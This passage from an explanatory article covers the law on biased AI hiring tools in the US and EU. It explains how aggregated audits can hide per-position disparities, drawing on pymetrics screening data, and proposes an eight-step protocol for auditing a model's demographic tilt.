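US law comes closer to equal treatment, at least for race and sex. Title VII forbids disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of such a characteristic. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said she had lost a promotion and then her post to gay colleagues. Some lower courts had required extra evidence from members of majority groups, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. A white man who loses a job because of a tilted model therefore faces the same standard of proof as anyone else.

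The difference between tastes and beliefs also matters little in law. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension fund on the grounds that women live longer on average. The belief was accurate, but the employer still had to treat women as individuals. By the same reasoning, an employer can't defend a model's preference for women by showing that women do the job better on average.

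Disparate treatment requires intent, and courts haven't settled whose intent counts when a model makes the choice and the employer doesn't know about its tilt. An employer who has read an audit showing the tilt would find it hard to claim ignorance. In decisions from 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court allowed employers to consider race or sex under temporary plans to correct a marked imbalance in their workforce, but an unnoticed tilt in purchased software is not such a plan.

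Since 2008, the Americans with Disabilities Act has barred people from claiming discrimination because they *lack* a disability. Under the act, a model's penalty for disabled candidates could be unlawful, while an equally large bonus for them would not be.

Title VII also covers disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a group. As a first check, regulators use the four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's. The typical tilt towards women, with 53 women picked for every 47 men, gives a ratio of 0.89 and would not be flagged. The future of disparate-impact claims is uncertain. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, note that a 2025 executive order from President Trump put them under scrutiny.

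The best-known American case concerns Workday, which sells AI-powered screening software. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true. Most audits of language models find the opposite tilt on race and sex, though Workday's software may not behave like those models. The age claim matches Bone and colleagues' finding of a penalty for candidates over 40.

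New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The audits compare selection rates by sex and race, but the law sets no maximum gap and doesn't require figures for disability or age. Bommasani and colleagues add that employers have discretion over whether the law covers them, and that official guidance seems to let a vendor merge data from several employers.

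The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so providers must assess whether they conform to the rules and keep monitoring them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for recruitment systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Existing EU bans on sex and race discrimination in employment apply in the meantime.

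### How an audit can miss a tilt

Merging data can hide serious disparities. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants by how they played online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each job, the software used a classifier, not a language model, trained to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in pymetrics's database did.

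In total, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6 per cent of the positions they could test failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions failed, and these received 14.7 per cent of their applications. If the software had recommended both groups at the highest group's rate for the positions that failed, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone forward.

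The games contained no obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each classifier. The disparities are between real applicants, so they don't show that the software would treat two identical players differently. Most applicants also did not report their race. But totals can hide tilts in opposite directions in a language model too, as they did among the employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

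Separate results for each position do not show what happens to one person who applies to many. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4 per cent from all ten, more than if the decisions had been independent. Similar classifiers can evidently repeat an unfavourable judgement of the same person. In the researchers' simulations of wider applications, people would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In the records of Kline and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the rate of rejection everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

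An audit can also make an incompetent model look fair. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster tested eight AI platforms for bias and then checked whether they could tell qualified candidates from mismatched and unqualified ones. Some of the platforms that had looked unbiased were only matching keywords. Such a system gives two résumés with the same keywords the same score whatever the names, but it would also give a high score to an unqualified person who copied the job advertisement. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and recommends auditing competence alongside bias. Similarly, the base models in Wang and colleagues' audit had tiny tilts partly because they chose almost at random.

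### An audit protocol

An auditor could take the following steps to find out why a model tilts. The model's written explanations often omit race and gender, so they can't replace these steps.

1. Choose the groups, prompts and measures in advance and publish them. Khan and colleagues recommend this because small changes of method can produce almost any picture of a model's preferences.
2. Test competence first. Give the model pairs in which one candidate is clearly better, in both orders. If it can't reliably find the better one, a lack of tilt means little.
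3. Swap the group labels on the same files and present each pair in both orders. Do the same with an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, to see how large a difference arises from something that should carry no weight.
4. Vary the format and the threshold. Ask for scores, yes-or-no decisions and choices with and without the option of a tie, and tell the model to accept the best 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Use the employer's full prompt as well as a bare one. A tilt that changes direction with the threshold suggests a belief about spread, while one that appears only with certain company details depends on context.
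5. Ask in separate conversations how well each candidate would perform, and count refusals separately. Then state the candidates' exact future output and repeat the choice. A preference that remains is probably a taste or a trained rule.
6. Compare the base model with each stage of tuning where the developer has released them. Measure the tilt relative to the weight on experience or grades as well as in log odds, so that less random choices don't look like a new preference.
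7. Include groups that developers probably did not have in mind. Overcorrection predicts an advantage for groups that feature heavily in safety training, and little or none for those that do not. Disability and age are obvious candidates, but so are regional accents, military service and less familiar religions.
8. Report every position separately. A tilt of 53 to 47 takes about 2,200 choices to detect reliably, so an auditor with 200 choices for each of 50 jobs could find the average tilt but would miss most differences between the jobs.
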